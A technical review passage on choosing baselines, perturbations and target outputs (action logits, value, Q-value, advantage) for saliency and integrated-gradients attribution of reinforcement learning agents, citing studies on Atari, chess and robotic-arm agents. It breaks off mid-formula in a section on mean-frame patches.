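# Choosing baselines and perturbations for gradient attribution on agent observations

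## What attribution on an agent's observation measures, and why it needs a reference input

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a trained neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Many of these methods were first used on image classifiers, where the input is a photograph and the output is the score of a label such as "reflex camera". Researchers have since applied them to agents trained by reinforcement learning, to find out which pixels of a game screen or which sensor readings of a robot contributed to an action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 54 works that explain an agent's single actions through the importance of input features. Of these, 32 produce saliency maps, which show the attribution as a heat map over the image. The main methods calculate the scores differently, but they all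 compare the observation with another input, and for an agent that input is hard to choose.

### The agent and its outputs

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a reward and a new observation. The observation may omit part of the environment's state, as when a robot's arm blocks the camera's view of the object it should reach. It is usually a pixel frame or a vector of state variables such as joint angles and speeds, and some agents take both. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, trained Fetch and Jaco robots on camera images, in some set-ups together with proprioceptive inputs (readings of the robot's own joints).

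Write $x$ for the observation and $a$ for an action. An agent's network may compute any of the following:

- The policy $\pi(a \mid x)$ is the function from observations to actions, here the probability of each action. With a fixed set of actions, the network first computes one raw score per action, the logit, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.
- The value function $V(x)$ is an estimate of the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted, if the agent carries on from here with its policy.
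- The Q-value $Q(x,a)$ is the same estimate for the case where the agent takes action $a$ now and follows its policy afterwards.
- The advantage $A(x,a) = Q(x,a) - V(x)$ is what remains once the general worth of the situation is gone, so that only what is specific to the action counts.

A deep Q-network outputs a Q-value for every action, while an actor-critic network, such as the one Dai and colleagues used, outputs a policy and a value. Textbooks define these quantities on the full state, but in practice the network receives only the observation. One observation thus yields many numbers, and an attribution usually explains one of them, which we call $F(x)$.

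### Why the plain gradient misleads

In a linear model, a feature's coefficient measures how strongly the output depends on that feature. The gradient $\partial F/\partial x_i$ is the natural counterpart in a deep network and takes a single backward pass to compute. It measures how the output would change if feature $i$ changed by a tiny amount, not how much the feature contributed to the current output.

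The gradient can miss a feature's contribution to the output when the function flattens out, a condition known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ must account for the whole rise because it is the only input. But the function is flat beyond $x = 1$, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and $x$ gets no credit.

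Real networks behave this way too. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually dimmed thirty random photographs to black and recorded the score that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer object-recognition network, gave to each photograph's top label. As brightness increased, the score levelled off for every photograph, and for most of them it was already flat at a fifth of full brightness. The scores before the softmax flattened as well, so explaining logits instead of probabilities does not avoid the problem. In one picture of a reflex camera, the pixels with the largest gradients were mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

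These measurements were made on an image classifier. Policy networks use many of the same building blocks, and Sundararajan and colleagues explain the result by saying that gradients fade once an input is far from the decision boundary. That explanation would also apply to an agent that already strongly favors one action, but how often it does would need to be checked on the specific agent.

### Integrated gradients

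The remedy is to look at gradients along the whole climb. Integrated gradients starts from a baseline $x'$, the reference input with which the method compares the real observation, and moves in a straight line to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x; x') = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $i$ indexes the input features (a colour channel of a pixel, or one state variable), $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the feature's values in the observation and the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the observation. The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature moves. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the feature's score is 1,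 the full rise in the output.

That the score equals the rise is no accident. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x-x'))$ be the output along the line. The chain rule gives the first line below and the fundamental theorem of calculus the second:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x;x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$$

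The attribution scores sum to the output at the observation minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. It holds for networks built from the usual components, because the few points where these are not differentiable do not affect the integral.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan argued for integrated gradients from two requirements. The first is sensitivity: if the observation and baseline differ in one feature and give different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement, as we saw with the flat function, while integrated gradients meets it because of completeness. The second is implementation invariance: two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs must get identical attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Gradients meet this requirement, but two competing methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation,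 do not, because they pass finite differences back through the layers and the chain rule does not hold for finite differences in general.

The derivation places no condition on $x'$. The sum is correct for a black frame, random noise or a frame from a different game, so passing a completeness check is evidence about the arithmetic but not about the baseline. Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided among the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that any smooth path between the same two endpoints gives the same sum, but possibly a different split. The argument for the straight line is that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features that play the same role and have the same values.

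### Occlusion and blurring

Occlusion needs no gradients. It replaces part of the observation and measures the change in the output. Let $m_R$ be a mask that equals 1 inside a region $R$ and 0 elsewhere, $r$ the filler, and $\odot$ multiplication element by element. Then

$$S_R(x) = F(x) - F\big((1 - m_R)\odot x + m_R \odot r\big)$$

Sliding $R$ across a frame produces a saliency map. For a state vector, $R$ is a single variable or a group of variables. To cover several outputs at once, Dai and colleagues take the Euclidean distance between the outputs before and after the perturbation, which measures the size of the effect but not its sign.

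Blurring is a milder perturbation than a grey patch. It replaces a small neighbourhood with a smoothed copy of the frame, using a mask that fades out towards its edge, so the neighbourhood loses its detail but keeps roughly its average colour. The score is again a difference between two outputs.

Occlusion scores do not satisfy completeness. If the output is the product $x_1 x_2$ and both features equal 1, setting either one to zero reduces the output to zero, so the two scores sum to 2 for an output of 1. If the output is instead the larger of the two features, setting either one alone to zero changes nothing, so both score zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call this a common pitfall of ablation in their 2016 paper. It matters for agents whenever two cues carry the same information, such as an enemy and its shadow.

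### A comparative question

All these scores explain an output by comparing it with the output at an altered input. This is true even of the plain gradient, whose altered input is infinitely close to the original. Changing the altered input therefore changes what the score explains.

Sarpong and Commey show this with the product $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature a score of ½ with the baseline (0, 0), but gives the first feature 0 and the second 1 with the baseline (1, 0). If $x_1$ stands for "an enemy is near", $x_2$ for "there is ammunition", and the output for an agent's preference for firing, the two facts share the credit equally when the baseline has neither an enemy nor ammunition. When the baseline already has an enemy, all the credit goes to the ammunition. Both results are correct, but someone who sees only the scores cannot tell which baseline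 was used.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) makes the same point about agents. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all orders in which the features could be revealed, so computing it requires knowing what the agent would do with some features hidden, which the policy does not define. The paper gives the example of a vehicle that turns right at a junction with a road sign showing a direction and a distance. One version of the vehicle relies on the direction alone and picks at random without it. Another turns right if it sees either the direction or the distance. The two behave identically when the whole sign is visible, but the direction gets 0.5 and the distance 0 for the first, while each gets 0.25 for the second. These values differ only because the two versions behave differently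 when information is missing. *ReShap* (2026), a later Shapley method for agents, also has to define the policy's output for a partly observed state before it can compute anything.

### Why a black image served for object recognition

People assign blame to a cause by imagining what would happen without it. Sundararajan and colleagues apply this idea to networks by using a baseline input to represent absence. For object recognition they propose a black image, which is a valid picture, contains no objects, and has a near-zero score for the label in question. When the baseline $x'$ has a score $F(x') \approx 0$, the attributions sum to approximately the output itself, so they can be read with little reference to the baseline. But a near-zero score is not enough to make a good baseline. A tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can produce an image whose score for "elephant"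 is zero, and attributions computed from that image could carry traces of the altered photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore ask that the baseline also convey a complete absence of signal.

An agent rarely has a neutral reference input. A black frame may never occur in its environment, or may have a specific meaning there, such as marking the break between two levels of a game. The agent also lacks a neutral output. A softmax over a thousand labels can give every label a probability near zero, but an agent with four actions must always give at least one of them a probability of 0.25 or more. A value estimate of zero isn't neutral either, because it is a prediction that rewards and penalties will cancel out or that none will come.

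The problem with a zero baseline is easier to see in state vectors. A joint angle of zero is a specific position, a speed of zero means standing still, and a distance of zero may mean a collision. Beechey and colleagues consider a special placeholder value for "unknown" but reject it for explaining an agent after training, because an agent that never learned what the placeholder means won't necessarily treat it as missing information. Training the agent to understand the placeholder would change the agent being explained.

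### Off-distribution inputs

An off-distribution input is unlike any the agent met in training, so training never constrained the agent's output on it, but the network still returns a number. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that models in general cannot have learned their predictions on masked inputs from the data, so those predictions depend largely on the model's prior and on training hyperparameters. Readers expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned to treat as evidence, so it misinforms them to the extent that it reflects the prior and hyperparameters instead.

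An input can be off-distribution without looking strange. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) considers a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Replacing only one of them produces a combination that can almost never occur, even though each value is ordinary by itself. An agent's state vector often contains many such dependencies, such as the one between position and distance to the goal. Visually simple inputs can also be off-distribution. Dai and colleagues found that, under some training conditions, agents trained on randomly varied colours and textures failed on the simulator's much simpler default visuals.

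The central difficulty is that the score can depend on how the network responds to an input it never encountered. Suppose two agents act identically on every observation that play can produce, and both estimate a value of 10 for the current frame. On a black frame, one network returns 3 and the other −5. With black as the baseline, integrated gradients must distribute a total of 7 for the first agent and 15 for the second, although nobody watching them play could tell them apart. Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to networks that agree on all inputs, including black frames. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations* cites work on models built to exploit this gap. They discriminate on a protected attribute for realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic inputs an explanation method uses, so the explanation looks fair.

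The response to an unfamiliar input such as a black frame is a fact about the network, and it may be what someone debugging the function or probing its robustness wants to know. But a reader can't infer from the score what the agent relies on during play, because a saliency map doesn't show how much of it comes from the unfamiliar input. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of perturbing the data from faults in the network or the attribution method. By their own account, the axioms exclude only faults of the method.

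A practitioner therefore first chooses which output to explain, because an input that is neutral for the value may be far from neutral for the choice of action. The practitioner then chooses a replacement, which can be a patch or blur for part of a frame, a baseline image for integrated gradients, or substitute values for state variables. After computing the scores, the practitioner inspects the altered inputs and repeats the process with another replacement to see whether the conclusion holds. Finally, if the environment allows it, the practitioner changes the object itself and watches what the agent does.

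## Deciding which output to explain: action, value or advantage

Hiding one object can change some of an agent's outputs a lot while leaving others unchanged. Suppose a game has two actions, "fire" and "wait", and the network estimates their Q-values as 10 and 9, so the agent fires. If we hide the score display, the Q-values drop to 6 and 5, and the agent still fires. If we hide an enemy instead, they become 9 and 10, and the agent waits.

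The display scores 4 and the enemy 1 when we explain the Q-value of firing, even though hiding the display had no effect on the choice and hiding the enemy reversed it. Explaining the advantage instead ranks the enemy first. If we use the mean Q-value as the value of the state, the advantage of firing is 10 − 9.5 = 0.5. It is still 0.5 without the display (6 − 5.5) and falls to −0.5 without the enemy (9 − 9.5), so the display scores 0 and the enemy scores 1.

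Both rankings are correct. A Q-value is the mean over actions plus the action's advantage over that mean, so a drop in the Q-value can be split into the same two parts. For the display, the whole drop of 4 is in the mean, which reflects how well the game is going. For the enemy, the whole drop of 1 is in the advantage, which reflects how the action compares with the others. The table gives the size of the change for six possible outputs.

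| Output explained | What the scores describe | Display hidden | Enemy hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value of firing | How good firing looks | 4 | 1 |
| Mean Q-value | How good the situation looks, whatever the action | 4 | 0 |
| Advantage of firing over the mean | How much better firing looks than the average action | 0 | 1 |
| Q-value of firing minus Q-value of waiting | Why the agent fires rather than waits | 0 | 2 |
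| Softmax probability of firing | How far firing outweighs all the alternatives | 0 | 0.46 |
| Half the squared distance between all Q-values | Any change in the outputs | 16 | 1 |

The row to read depends on what the practitioner wants to know. A better filler for the hidden pixels would not settle that choice, because every row uses the same altered observations. This is one reason to choose the output before the baseline.

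### Outputs of the policy

The logit of the chosen action, the most obvious output to explain, can change without any change in behaviour, because the softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. For example, the logits (2, 1) and (5, 4) give the same probabilities. An object that raises both logits by 3 would get a high score even though the agent would act the same way without it.

The difference between two logits does not have this problem. It equals $\log\big(\pi(a \mid x)/\pi(b \mid x)\big)$, the log odds of action $a$ against action $b$, so attributing it explains why the agent prefers one to the other. Action $b$ is usually the runner-up or the action an observer expected. It should stay the same for all perturbations of the frame, even if another action becomes the runner-up in some of them. Otherwise, the scores within one map explain different comparisons.

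An action's probability takes all the alternatives into account but is compressed near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 makes almost no difference to what the agent does, but it lowers the log-odds against all other actions by 2.3. The probability is therefore better suited to asking how often the agent would behave differently, while the log-odds are more informative about what supports a decision the agent is already nearly certain to make. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus et al., 2018) uses logits because they gave sharper maps than the softmax outputs, a reason based on how the maps look rather than on which quantity they explain.

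Some methods produce a map for each action. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) trains a separate network to generate these maps from the observation, scoring every pixel between 0 and 1. A reader can compare the map for the action taken with the map for an alternative. Policies for robots with continuous actions usually have no logits, because they output a number for each motor. The simplest target for these policies is one motor command at a time, with its sign kept.

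### Value, Q-value and advantage

Attributions of the value function explain why a situation looks good or bad to the agent. Greydanus and colleagues made maps of both policy and value attributions for actor-critic agents, and found that the regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered to the value. In Breakout, the trained agent's policy map centred on the ball and paddle, while its value map highlighted the corner of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel. In Space Invaders, the policy map marked the next alien to shoot, while the value map still marked one that the agent had just destroyed. These are interpretations of selected frames, but anyone who saw only the value map would have misjudged what the agent was aiming at.

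The Q-value of the chosen action mixes the two kinds of information, as in the example. It suits questions about the expected return from an action, such as why the agent assigns a high value to a risky move. The sign of the attribution is worth keeping because it shows whether a feature raises or lowers the Q-value. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) removes whole objects from the frame and treats an object as "bad" if the Q-value rises without it.

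A Q-value can also be split by type of reward. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) drew separate maps for each reward component of a strategy-game agent, so viewers could see which objects affected each kind of expected reward. Saulières reports that in a later user study by Anderson's group, participants understood the agent better when the explanation included the reward components, although some participants may have been overloaded.

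The advantage is the natural choice for questions about the action, but as usually defined, the chosen action's advantage has zero gradient for an agent that always takes the best action. The value of a state then equals its highest Q-value, so this advantage is exactly zero and stays zero under any small change that leaves the same action on top. Occlusion has much the same problem, because a perturbation that raises the runner-up's Q-value from 9 to 9.9 scores zero if the chosen action still ranks first.

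*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) uses separate streams for value and advantage, and subtracts the mean advantage instead of the maximum. The advantage of the best action is then no longer fixed at zero. However, the value stream now equals the mean Q-value over all actions, including those the agent would never take, so it no longer estimates the value of the agent's policy. The output being explained must include the subtraction, because without it, adding any amount to one stream and subtracting it from the other would leave the Q-values unchanged.

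Wang and colleagues mapped the gradients of the two streams for a trained agent in Enduro, a driving game. The value stream was sensitive to the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream responded little to the image when the road ahead was clear, but did respond when a car was immediately in front. This real network shows the same pattern as the display and the enemy, although Wang and colleagues showed only two frames and used plain gradients.

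Measuring advantage against the mean Q-value is misleading when one action is much worse than the others. With Q-values of 10, 9 and −50, the best action has an advantage of about 20.3. If hiding an object raises the third value to 8, that advantage drops to 1, even though the agent still chooses the same action and its margin over the runner-up hasn't changed. In such cases, it is safer to explain the difference between the best action and the runner-up.

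None of these outputs is standard. Saulières sorts nine perturbation-based methods by the output they measure. Four use the policy and value function, four use the Q-function, and one uses the advantage. Two saliency maps from different papers may therefore differ without either being wrong.

### What a neutral baseline means for each output

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input with a near-zero score. This suits a network whose output lies between 0 and 1, where zero means the label is absent.

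A value function has no such zero. Suppose a designer adds a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of a task that never ends. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the weight given to the next step's reward, the value of every observation rises by

$$c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

For $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 100. The best actions are the same as before, but an input that had a value of 0 now has a value of 100. The attributions for any given baseline do not change, because the constant cancels when the baseline's output is subtracted. But someone following the near-zero rule would pick a different baseline and get a different explanation of the same behaviour.

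The meaning of "near" zero also depends on the rewards. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports Q-values of around 1 in some states of a Pac-Man agent and around 50 in others. Some of the agents tested gave large negative Q-values to a fully perturbed frame, and sometimes the perturbed frame got a higher value than the real one. If the real frame has a value of 10 and the baseline 12, the attributions sum to −2. Some plots divide attributions by their total to show percentages, which here would give a feature that raises the value by 1 a contribution of −50%. It is better to leave the attributions in their original units and report both outputs next to them.

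Outputs that compare actions have a natural zero, because a difference of zero between two logits or two Q-values means that the agent is indifferent between the two actions. If a black frame gives Q-values of −5 for both firing and waiting, it is neutral for the choice between them but not for the value of the state. If the Q-values were 3 and −3, their mean would be zero, but the agent would strongly prefer one action. For the probability of one of $n$ actions, the neutral point is $1/n$. For the value, a practitioner can aim for a baseline whose output is close to the agent's average value during play, so that the scores explain why the current moment is better or worse than usual.

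Once the baseline is fixed, comparing actions with integrated gradients takes little computation. The method is linear, so subtracting the map for waiting from the map for firing gives exactly the map for the difference between their Q-values. With one map per action, you can get the map for any such difference, or for an action's advantage over the mean, by subtraction. This does not work for softmax probabilities or for a maximum over actions, because they are not linear in the network's outputs.

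### A test with randomised layers

Huber and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the choice of output can matter more than the choice of perturbation. They trained deep Q-networks on the Atari games Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They then computed saliency maps for 1,000 states of each game with five perturbation-based methods, including simple occlusion and the blur-based method of Greydanus and colleagues.

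They then replaced each network's learned parameters with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back one layer at a time. After each step they redrew the maps and compared them with the originals using three similarity measures. A map that reflects what the agent learned should change considerably when the learning is erased. They also compared each map with an inverted copy, so that a change of sign alone would not count as a difference.

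The blur-based maps barely changed when the output layer was randomised, although this layer turns the network's internal features into scores for the actions. The occlusion maps changed much more. The two methods differ in two respects, and Huber and colleagues varied each separately:

- They covered the circles with black instead of blurring them, and the result stayed almost the same.
- They kept the blur but measured only the change in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the distance between all Q-values. The maps now depended far more on the learned parameters.

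Their explanation is that a distance over all actions measures a general disturbance in the output layer, whereas the chosen action's score reflects a more specific change. There is also a geometric reason to expect this. If a perturbation changes the last hidden layer by $\Delta h$ and the output layer has weights $W$, the outputs change by $W\Delta h$. For random weights, the squared length of $W\Delta h$ tends to grow with the squared length of $\Delta h$, whatever its direction, while the change in a single output also depends on the direction. A map based on the distance over all actions therefore still shows where the hidden layer reacts to the image, even though randomizing the weights has removed the agent's preferences.

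Methods that work from a hidden layer can lose the link to the decision in the same way. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) keep that link by selecting the neurons of the last hidden layer that account for at least 90% of the output's relevance, then weighting each neuron's map by its share. They also repeated their main results with gradient-based and perturbation-based methods.

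The randomisation test can detect a bad method, but passing it does not show that a method is good, since a map may change with the parameters and still mark the wrong pixels. The test can also wrongly flag a method. LIME, which scores pre-cut segments of the image, produced maps that stayed highly similar on one of the three measures, probably because the borders between segments were the same in every map.

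### SARFA: change that is specific to one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) criticised both whole-vector distances and plain Q-value differences in *Explain Your Move*. In one of their chess examples, White's best move uses a bishop to trap the black rook and queen. The white queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the Q-values of all moves, so any method based on the value or a single Q-value gives it a high score. Removing a certain black pawn improves a different bishop move and so changes the policy, although the return of the move played stays the same.

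Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to give both pieces a low score. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the perturbed observation and $a$ the chosen action. A softmax over the Q-values gives the relative standing of the action, and the method measures how much of it is lost:

$$P(x,a) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(x,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(x,a) - P(\tilde{x},a)$$

If the perturbation shifts all Q-values equally, $\Delta p$ is zero, which takes care of the queen. To deal with the pawn, a second softmax leaves out the chosen action, and a Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the balance among the remaining actions has changed:

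$$P_{\text{rem}}(x,b) = \frac{e^{Q(x,b)}}{\sum_{c \neq a} e^{Q(x,c)}}, \qquad D = \sum_{b \neq a} P_{\text{rem}}(\tilde{x},b)\,\log\frac{P_{\text{rem}}(\tilde{x},b)}{P_{\text{rem}}(x,b)}$$

The divergence becomes a similarity $K$ between 0 and 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of $K$ and $\Delta p$, which is low if either of them is low:

$$K = \frac{1}{1+D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

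In the game with two actions, leaving out the chosen action leaves only one, so $D = 0$ and $K = 1$. The display scores 0 and the enemy 0.63. The definition of $K$ in an implementation needs checking, because the appendix of Huber and colleagues describes $K$ as the divergence itself. With that definition, the enemy would score zero, and in larger games a greater disturbance of the other actions would raise the score instead of lowering it.

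SARFA lowers a feature's score when hiding it changes the balance among the other actions, which can understate a relevant feature. Suppose an enemy stands on the left, and the Q-values are 5 for going right, 0 for going left and 4 for staying. Hiding the enemy raises the value of going left to 5 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability of going right falls by $\Delta p = 0.31$, and the score is 0.30, whereas it would be 0.47 if the balance between going left and staying had not changed. The enemy is a good reason not to go left, but its score is reduced because it affects the choice through the value of going left. To explain why the agent avoids going left, the difference between the Q-values for going right and going left is more informative.

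The softmax also makes the score depend on the reward scale. If all rewards are ten times larger, the Q-values 10 and 9 become 100 and 90, and the softmax value for firing rises from 0.73 to more than 0.9999. These values are not the probabilities with which a deep Q-network acts, since it usually takes the action with the highest Q-value. If hiding a feature raises the softmax value of the chosen action, $\Delta p$ is negative and the harmonic mean is no longer meaningful, so such features should be reported separately.

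Part of the evidence for SARFA is a study in which Puri and colleagues gave forty chess players fifteen puzzles, with or without saliency maps for the moves of the chess engine Stockfish. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map, 72% with SARFA maps, 41% with maps made by the method of Greydanus and colleagues, and 25% with maps of plain Q-value differences. Players therefore did worse with maps of the less specific outputs than with no map. The study shows that the SARFA maps were useful hints, but a map can point people to the right pieces without reflecting how the engine chose its move.

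Huber and colleagues tested the maps against the agents. All the other methods regularly highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps they looked at did. In their insertion tests, SARFA did best for the advantage and occlusion did best for the state value, but only when the perturbations matched.

### When any change in behaviour matters

Distances between whole output vectors are still useful for questions about the whole policy. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, wanted to know how much the policy changes when information disappears from a region. An agent that samples its actions will sometimes take the second or third most likely one, so changes in those probabilities matter too. Any change also matters when checking whether an advertisement in the background can affect a robot at all. A score for the chosen action alone could miss an object that shifts probability from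 one alternative to another.

The randomisation result doesn't refute this use. Greydanus and colleagues designed the distance for the logits of actor-critic agents, but Huber and colleagues applied it to the Q-values of deep Q-networks, where a shift common to all actions reflects the value of the state. The result does show that the distance explains a particular decision poorly.

Even for questions about the whole policy, the raw distance can mislead because it counts shifts that don't change behaviour. In the opening example, it gives the display a score of 16 and the enemy a score of 1. Subtracting the mean from each vector before taking the distance changes these scores to 0 and 1. For an agent that samples its actions, a divergence between the action probabilities before and after the perturbation also ignores these shifts, and it measures the change in behaviour directly.

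## Choosing what to put over part of a frame: patches, blurs and object removal

After fixing the output, the practitioner chooses what to show the agent in place of the part of the frame under test. All the options mix the frame with a filler, as in the occlusion formula. They differ in the filler and in the mask, which can have a hard edge, a soft edge or the outline of an object. An ideal filler would remove the information in the region without adding any. No filler does this in every environment, and different fillers fail in different ways.

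### A patch of constant colour

In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs to see which parts an image classifier relied on. The square removes everything beneath it, but it also adds a new colour and four straight edges. Greydanus and colleagues rejected grey patches for this reason. They gave the example that a grey square might make a classifier more confident that an image shows an elephant, but they did not test it. They compared their own maps with the plain gradient, not with a grey patch.

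The risk is greater in simple games, because many objects are plain rectangles. A light patch in Pong can pass for a paddle, and a coloured patch in Breakout can pass for a brick. A black patch on a black background only removes any object it covers. The right colour depends on the game and on the preprocessing. A pixel value of zero is black if values run from 0 to 1, but mid-grey if the code first subtracts the average brightness. Displaying one altered frame is enough to check the patch's colour.

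### A local blur

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a filler that adds as little as possible, so they took it from the frame itself. Their perturbation at pixel $(i,j)$ of the current frame $I_t$ is

$$\Phi(I_t, i, j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t, \sigma_A) \odot M(i,j)$$

Here $A(I_t, \sigma_A)$ is the frame blurred with a Gaussian of width $\sigma_A = 3$ pixels. The mask $M(i,j)$ is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on $(i,j)$ with a standard deviation of 5 pixels (variance 25). If the mask peaks at 1, it falls to 0.61 at 5 pixels from the centre and to 0.14 at 10, so the blurred area has no visible border.

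The score for the policy is

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the vector of logits, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with only the latest frame perturbed. The score for the value function has the same form, with the value in place of the logits.

They interpret the blur as added uncertainty about position. In Pong, it spreads the ball's pixels over a wider area, so the policy has less information about where the ball is. They also relate the score to the gradient, since the change in the logits approximates the network's slope in the direction from the real frame to the blurred one. A plain gradient can point in a direction that has no visual meaning, and they suggest that their maps are easier to interpret because the blur rules out such directions.

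They used the maps to make claims about strategy. For the strong agents, they watched saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each:

- In Pong, the agent often wins with a shot that the built-in opponent can't return. While it prepared this shot, the map marked little besides the agent's own paddle, and afterwards it marked only the ball. Greydanus and colleagues conclude that the agent exploits an opponent whose movements are fully predictable.
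- In Space Invaders, the agent picks out individual aliens instead of spraying shots at dense groups.
- In Breakout, the value map's focus on the tunnel appears within a single frame and lasts until the tunnel is finished, which suggests that the agent switches into a separate mode of play.
- A weak Ms. Pac-Man agent did not track the ghosts. This led the researchers to look at the reward, and they found that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it.

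These are interpretations of videos, but one experiment had a known answer. Greydanus and colleagues added "hint pixels" to the top of the frame that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict that move. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly differed in all three games. They also showed 31 students videos of both Breakout agents. The share who thought the agent that relied on the hints had the more robust strategy was 48% without maps and 26% with them. The experiment shows that the blur can find a small cue that an agent depends on, but not whether it finds a large cue or one that the agent could do without.

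### What a blur leaves in place

Blurring a uniform region gives back the same region. For a bright square on a dark background, a Gaussian blur of width 3 leaves the following share of the contrast at the square's centre:

| Side of the square | Contrast left at the centre |
|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 7% |
| 6 pixels | 47% |
| 12 pixels | 91% |
| 18 pixels | 99% |

Blurring almost erases a small object such as a ball, but it changes the colour of a large panel only near its edges. Small objects and outlines therefore score higher in maps made with a blur. A score near zero inside a large uniform area is uninformative, because the blur barely changed the image the agent received.

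Blurring can miss an agent's reliance on the colour of an area. In one task studied by Beylier and colleagues, a simulated arm has to press one of four buttons, and the colour of a display determines which one. If the display takes up a large part of the image, blurring its middle would barely change the colour, so the score would be near zero even for an agent that depends entirely on it. Replacing the colour with another one that the display shows during the task is a better test.

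Empty space poses the same problem. A clear road is a good reason to accelerate, but blurring the image does not add any obstacles. Testing whether the agent uses the empty space requires putting something there, such as another car.

### Noise

Noise replaces each pixel in the region with a random value. This removes shapes and colours, even in uniform areas, which a blur can't test. But it adds strong contrast between neighbouring pixels, which most agents never see in training.

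An agent may respond to this contrast regardless of what the noise covers. Dai and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the whole camera image without hiding any part of it. Their Fetch agents still reached the target in at least 97% of test episodes. The Jaco agents trained without randomised visuals dropped from 99.5% to 64% if they had only the camera, and to 48% if they also had joint readings. A small patch of noise would disturb an agent less, but part of the patch's score could still come from the noise itself.

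The score also changes with each random draw, so it has to be averaged over multiple draws. If the output varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 between draws, reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 draws per location. Noise is easiest to justify when the agent's training observations contained similar noise.

### A patch cut from the mean frame

Dai and colleagues found a case where the blur itself misled the agent. They trained simulated Fetch and Jaco arms to reach a target that appears in a new position in each episode, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. The camera image was 64 by 64 pixels, in colour, and the only reward was 1 for coming within 10 cm of the target's centre. They did five training runs for each of eight set-ups: two robots, each with or without randomised visuals and with or without joint readings.

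When Dai and colleagues applied the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, some agents sometimes mistook the blurred spot for the target. Dai and colleagues blame the attribution method, and not necessarily the agent, but do not say how many agents were affected. The target was a small sphere, so a soft round spot may have looked similar at this resolution. When an agent makes this mistake, a high score on an empty part of the table reflects its response to an apparent second target and gives no information about what was there before the blur.

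They therefore replaced the blur with a patch from the mean frame. They averaged frames from a large set of test episodes and covered a circle 5 pixels in radius with the matching part of the average. The circle hides about 79 of the image's 4,096 pixels (2%). They intended the patch to show the agent what it would see there on average. The evidence for the improvement is visual, as the example maps no longer show the earlier artefacts. The mean frame also improved their integrated gradients maps.

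The mean frame works well here because the camera stays still and the target keeps moving. Suppose an object of colour $o$ covers a certain pixel in a fraction $p$ of the frames, and the background there has colour $b$. The mean is then

$$(1-p)\,b + p\,o$$

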